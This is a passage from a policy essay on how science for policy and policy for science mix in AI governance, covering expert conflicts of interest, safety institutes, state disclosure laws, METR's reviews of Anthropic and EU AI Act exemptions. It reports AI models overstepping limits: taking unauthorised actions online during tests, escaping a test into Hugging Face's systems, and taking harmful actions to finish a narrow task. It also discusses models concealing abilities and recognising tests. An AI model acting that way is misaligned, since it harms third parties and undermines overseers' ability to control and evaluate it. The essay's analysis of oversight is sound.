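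Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, doubted that advisers can keep to the arbiter's role. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990) she studied the committees that advise American regulators on chemicals, drugs and other hazards. She concluded that advisers cannot confine themselves to technical questions, because they must judge which studies to trust and how much uncertainty to tolerate, and those judgements involve values.

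Two members of an expert panel can agree on the facts and still vote in opposite ways on a qualified alert. Suppose both think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous. The first thinks that missing a real danger would be 19 times as bad as raising a false alarm, and the second thinks it would be 4 times as bad. If missing a danger is *m* times as bad as a false alarm, a member should vote for an alert when the probability of danger is above 1/(1 + *m*). That threshold is 5 per cent for the first member, who votes for the alert, and 20 per cent for the second, who votes against it.

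By Jasanoff's argument, an alert from the panel would express a judgement about acceptable risk as well as a scientific finding, even if the panel's members are honest. The panel can still be useful, but this is a good reason for the AI Office to keep the final decision.

The AI Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. Constantin reported that, according to lawyers, this puts the companies' tests in the Hugging Face case out of the Commission's reach. Even a unanimous panel could not settle how far the exemption extends, which is a matter for the Commission and ultimately the courts. If it does cover such tests, lawmakers would have to decide whether to narrow it. Stricter rules might prevent some escapes, but they might also discourage companies from running the tests that reveal dangerous behaviour.

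## Whether the two can be kept apart in AI

Testing an AI model is a kind of research, so a law on how companies test their models is policy for science. It also involves science for policy, because its purpose is to protect the public and lawmakers need expert advice to write it. The two also mix elsewhere in AI policy, wherever the same experts, institute or law serves both.

### Experts with two interests

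Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report and sits on both the UN and EU panels, also founded LawZero, a nonprofit that does research on safer AI with philanthropic money. In July 2025 the British government named him as an adviser to the Alignment Project, AISI's research fund, together with Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who sits on OpenAI's board. These roles are public, and both men are well qualified for them. But overlaps of this kind give rise to a common argument against trusting experts on AI risk:

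1. Governments rely on experts to estimate how dangerous frontier AI is.
2. Many of these experts belong to organisations that receive money to study or reduce the danger.
3. The higher the estimate, the more money these organisations can expect.
4. People tend to judge in their own favour, even when they try to be honest.

If all this is true, the estimates are probably too high. By the same reasoning, estimates from experts who work for AI companies are probably too low, because a high estimate may lead to rules that cost their employers money.

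The first two premises are hard to dispute, but the third is weaker. Most of the money for AI safety research comes from philanthropy, and the largest funder was convinced of the risk years ago, so an adviser's estimate to a government probably changes the total very little. A researcher who mainly wanted money would also earn more at a frontier company. Selection is a better reason for caution, because people often go into safety research already thinking the risk is high. A panel of safety researchers would therefore lean toward high estimates even if nobody paid them.

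The company version has exceptions too. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the company argued for a stronger version of California's AI safety law, SB 53, than the one that passed. Amodei was replying to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, who had criticised a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress. That bill would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. An official therefore can't infer from who pays an expert whether the expert's advice will favour a particular rule.

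Even if all four premises hold, they establish only the direction of the error, not its size. Suppose advisers estimate a 30 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and an official who suspects that self-interest has doubled their figure halves it to 15 per cent. This changes the decision if the official would restrict any model with a risk above 20 per cent, but not if the limit is 5 per cent.

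Brooks's distinction helps here, as it did with the physicists who advised presidents, because an adviser has a direct financial interest in how much a government spends on research but only an indirect one in the estimate of risk. An official who dismisses the estimate because its author wants a grant may miss a real danger. But it is also a mistake to approve the grant on the basis of the estimate alone, since a serious risk establishes social need but not scientific opportunity, and the money might do more good if it were spent on inspectors.

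The usual reply to the conflict-of-interest argument is that few people without a conflict have the necessary knowledge. A panel that excluded everyone with a stake in safety research or in an AI company would struggle to judge an evaluation of a frontier model. Disclosure, which the EU panel requires, at least shows officials where to look for bias. A mixed panel includes people with a motive to find flaws in each other's estimates, but their opposite biases may differ in strength and so may not cancel out. Lay members usually have no stake in the grants or the profits, but they depend on the experts to explain the evidence.

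In *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser argue for bringing in outsiders because self-policing by experts has rarely, if ever, been enough. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked his colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. They refused, so he persuaded some journals to hold papers back. Soviet physicists noticed the absence of fission papers in *Physical Review*, took it as a sign that nuclear weapons were a serious possibility, and pressed their own government harder to act.

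Their main example is recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. In the mid-1970s the biologist Paul Berg and others called for a voluntary pause in some of this research. A meeting at Asilomar in California in February 1975, attended almost entirely by life scientists, proposed safety rules that became the basis of federal guidelines for government-funded researchers in June 1976. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, also intervened, though people often cite Asilomar as proof that scientists can govern themselves. Its mayor held a public hearing on the research at Harvard and MIT on the evening the guidelines came out, and the city went on to set up a review board.

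The board met in public twice a week that autumn while scientists explained their plans to nonspecialists. The city was prepared to ban the research if the board could not agree on rules that the council would accept. The ordinance of February 1977 added a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections to the requirements in the federal guidelines. Cambridge nevertheless became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

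In the third case, the polygraph or "lie detector", scientists mostly gave sound warnings, but these had little effect outside the courts. In 1983, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported limited evidence that the test worked, and estimated that employers outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year. Branscomb called Brooks the agency's "intellectual father".

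These cases show that scientists could not control what governments, neighbours and employers did with their work. They are weaker evidence that lay members correct biased estimates of risk, because most of the dangers Berg's group feared from recombinant DNA did not appear. The Cambridge board shows that lay people can follow a technical dispute well enough to write workable rules. But its task was easier because university scientists could describe their experiments openly, whereas AI companies keep much of the relevant evidence confidential.

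### Institutes with several jobs

AISI tests frontier models and advises the British government on what it finds, which is science for policy. Its grants to outside researchers are policy for science. Combining these jobs is useful because people who test models learn which measurements are missing and can then fund work on them. But OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models AISI tests, help fund the grants. An institute in this position might hesitate to publish a damaging test result. It might also favour research that supports the methods it already uses.

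AISI's tests can be dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI reported in August 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and was running it without its cyber safeguards. Any rules on such testing would therefore need to cover AISI, a government body that would also be an obvious source of advice on writing them.

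At the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the tension is between assessing an industry and helping it. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the department changed its name from the US AI Safety Institute and told it to develop voluntary standards, test models for national security risks, serve as the industry's main contact in government and guard against foreign rules that would burden American companies. Its tasks did not include running a grant fund like AISI's.

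Brooks had seen this tension in nuclear power. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it, and in the 1950s Brooks served on its committee for reactor safety. Early on, he chaired long, hostile hearings over a plant near Detroit that a car workers' union opposed. The experience made him ask whether the same agency should do both jobs. In 1974 Congress separated them, giving regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

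Branscomb recounts that Brooks doubted the separation had been wise. Brooks thought his old committee had done a better job than the new commission. He also believed that the split had made government and industry adversaries, and that this had largely caused the industry's near-collapse, though he accepted that the industry's own failings were partly to blame. His experience gives his view some weight, but he was comparing his own committee with its successor. The industry also suffered from rising construction costs, slower growth in demand for electricity and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, so it is hard to say how much the split contributed.

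The case for the split is that an agency responsible for an industry's success has a motive to avoid bad news about it. Alvin Weinberg, who proposed the criteria for scientific choice, directed the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratory at Oak Ridge. He lost that post in 1973 after pressing his concerns about reactor safety, as he recalled in his memoir, *The First Nuclear Era* (1994). A regulator with no duty to promote reactors would have had less reason to object to his raising those concerns.

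Congress separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation, but it did not separate science for policy from policy for science. It gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own research office, so the regulator could produce evidence without relying on the agency that promoted reactors. For AISI, a closer parallel than giving up its grants would be to keep them and move out of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is also responsible for expanding Britain's AI industry.

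Brooks's worry about hostility would still apply. AISI has no legal power to demand access to models, so it depends on the companies' cooperation. The European Commission can now compel access and has less to lose from a bad relationship with them.

### Laws that produce evidence

Three American states have passed laws requiring AI companies to produce information about risk. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ basic calculations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

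Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The office also receives summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and they face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that Illinois's SB 315 is similar but adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state.

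Researchers learn less from these laws than regulators do. Both can read the published frameworks, and a researcher can compare how different companies define a dangerous capability. But California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and the public will see only anonymised, combined information from them. Officials may learn how a particular agent escaped from a test, while an academic trying to prevent the next escape learns little more than that some escapes occurred. Lawmakers can easily overlook this loss if they think of reporting only as a tool of enforcement. One remedy would be to give approved researchers confidential access to the reports.

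SB 53 also contains a provision that is purely policy for science. It created a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would support research on safe and beneficial AI. The cluster could help researchers who can't afford enough computing power, even if no company reports an incident.

Audits raise another difficulty. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing and verification puts "the cart before the horse". She argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is still new, with no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. An auditor could check that a company had run the tests it promised without knowing whether the tests worked.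 Cotra, who argues for more research, used to direct grants for technical AI safety research at Open Philanthropy, so she has experience of both science for policy and policy for science.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) illustrates the problem. It examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the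 review but did neither.

As advice on present risk, the review suggests that a regulator had no urgent reason to withdraw the July models, but that this reassurance will weaken as models become more capable. It also implies that some research is missing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges four limitations of its own, and each can be read both as advice on present risk and as a research need. The second and third columns below apply Brooks's distinction and do not come from Anthropic or METR.

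| Limitation in Anthropic's report | As advice to a regulator | As a question for a research funder |
|---|---|---|
| Models may have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes | Treat test scores as a minimum | How can testers bring out abilities that a model conceals? |
| Abilities may change suddenly as models grow | Require a new assessment for each larger model | Which early measurements predict a sudden change? |
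| Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes | Don't rely only on behaviour in tests | How can a test look the same to a model as real use? |
| Some misalignment may appear only in certain contexts and be hard to find | Collect incident reports from real use | How can researchers search for those contexts? |

A funder who read only the conclusion that risk was low might decide the research was unnecessary, and a regulator might infer from the list of gaps alone that the July models were already dangerous.

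An earlier review shows the same combination. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research and development, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but later evidence, including its own evaluations of the model, persuaded it. It recommended larger surveys with more detailed answers, and other measurements that would give earlier warning.

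By November METR had much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought that the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out the same day without most of its best evidence, which Anthropic had redacted, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Officials can still use METR's overall conclusions, but other researchers cannot check the redacted evidence or build on it. Publishing it would help both groups but might also speed up the development that worries them.

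Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Under terms Anthropic announced in October 2026, it can no longer veto METR's reports, which answers a small part of the criticism. A legal requirement like Illinois's would go further, because a company could not refuse to be audited, but it would not by itself deal with the social ties.

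Reliance on METR also fits an American pattern. Guston thought one of the most distinctive features of US policymaking was that the government listens relatively little to the experts in its own agencies and more to those in outside groups.

### Rules on building frontier AI

A drug company usually discovers a compound in the laboratory long before it sells a medicine, so lawmakers can regulate the two stages separately. With frontier AI, the stages overlap. A training run is an experiment whose result nobody can fully predict, and it also produces the model that the company will sell. The company may use that model for further research before any customer sees it.

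The EU AI Act tries to separate the research stage from later ones with two exemptions in Article 2. The first covers AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It would cover a university's experimental model, but not a model that a company builds for sale. The second covers research and testing before release, except testing in real-world conditions. The Act's preamble justifies the exemptions as supporting innovation and respecting the freedom of science, which are reasons of policy for science. Most of the rest of the Act regulates products.

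The EU's AI Act generally exempts research, but parts of it apply to the largest models while they are still at the research stage. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met, or will meet, the computing threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before training ends. The preamble also says that developers of such models should evaluate them before release.

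The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't clearly fall under any of these provisions, because it began in a test but did harm in the real world. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that breaks out of a test and into another company's computers doesn't obviously fit that definition, because nobody intended to test it there.

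In the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026, the company had deliberately removed its models' cyber safeguards to find out what the models could do. A lawmaker who treated such testing purely as a matter of product safety might reasonably forbid companies to run a powerful model without its safeguards. But a simple ban would have stopped that research and left regulators with less evidence about the models' abilities. Treating the testing purely as science would leave the decision to the researchers, although the owners of the computers that the models entered had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

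The Cambridge ordinance offers a model for AI. It let scientists keep their research questions but controlled how they contained the work, and inspections gave the public some assurance. A similar rule could require AI companies to isolate dangerous tests from the internet unless they had a good reason to connect them, and to report every escape. It would have to apply to outside evaluators too, since Anthropic traced its July incidents to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment.

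Such a rule would address only part of what went wrong. Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: the models engaged in motivated reasoning, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Regulators can require better isolation now, based on existing advice, but they can't usefully require a company to remove motivated reasoning from its models until researchers find a reliable way to do it. For that problem, it is more useful to decide which research to fund.

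A limit on the pace of AI development would combine science for policy and policy for science most completely. By September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing down part of their training to improve safety, and Cotra noted that a number of researchers and industry leaders wanted the whole field to slow down soon. A government that imposed such a limit would be using expert advice about risk to decide how fast a field of research may advance. Its officials might forget to exempt safety research that needs large models if they thought of the limit only as a product rule. People who saw it only as a restriction on science might reject it without asking whether the advice about risk was right.
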